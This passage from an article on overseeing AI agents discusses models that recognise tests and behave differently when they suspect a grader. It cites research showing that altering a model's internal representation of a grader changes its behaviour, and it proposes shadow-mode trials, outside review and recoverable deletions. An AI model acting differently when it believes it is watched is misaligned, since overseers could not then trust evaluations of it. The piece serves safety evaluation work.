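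The earlier plan to run the agent in shadow mode on requests to close accounts also helps here. Those requests are real and consequential, so they match the future job better than thousands more refunds would.

Developers can do more because they have access to the model itself. They could measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, as well as how often it suspects one. Højmark and colleagues cite work on Claude Fable 5 in which altering the model's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour. They also suggest that their own method could measure other tendencies that are hard to test because models recognise tests. For example, researchers could train two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about how much damage an action can do, then compare how carefully each copy acts.

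Outside reviewers could check such results if they had more than a company's own report. METR expects different terms for its future reviews of Anthropic.

Meanwhile, a company can rely less on predicting its agent's behaviour by making each decision less dangerous. The 30-day recovery period suggested earlier for deleted accounts would do this, but only if the agent can't access the recovery copies and someone checks the deletions before the period ends.
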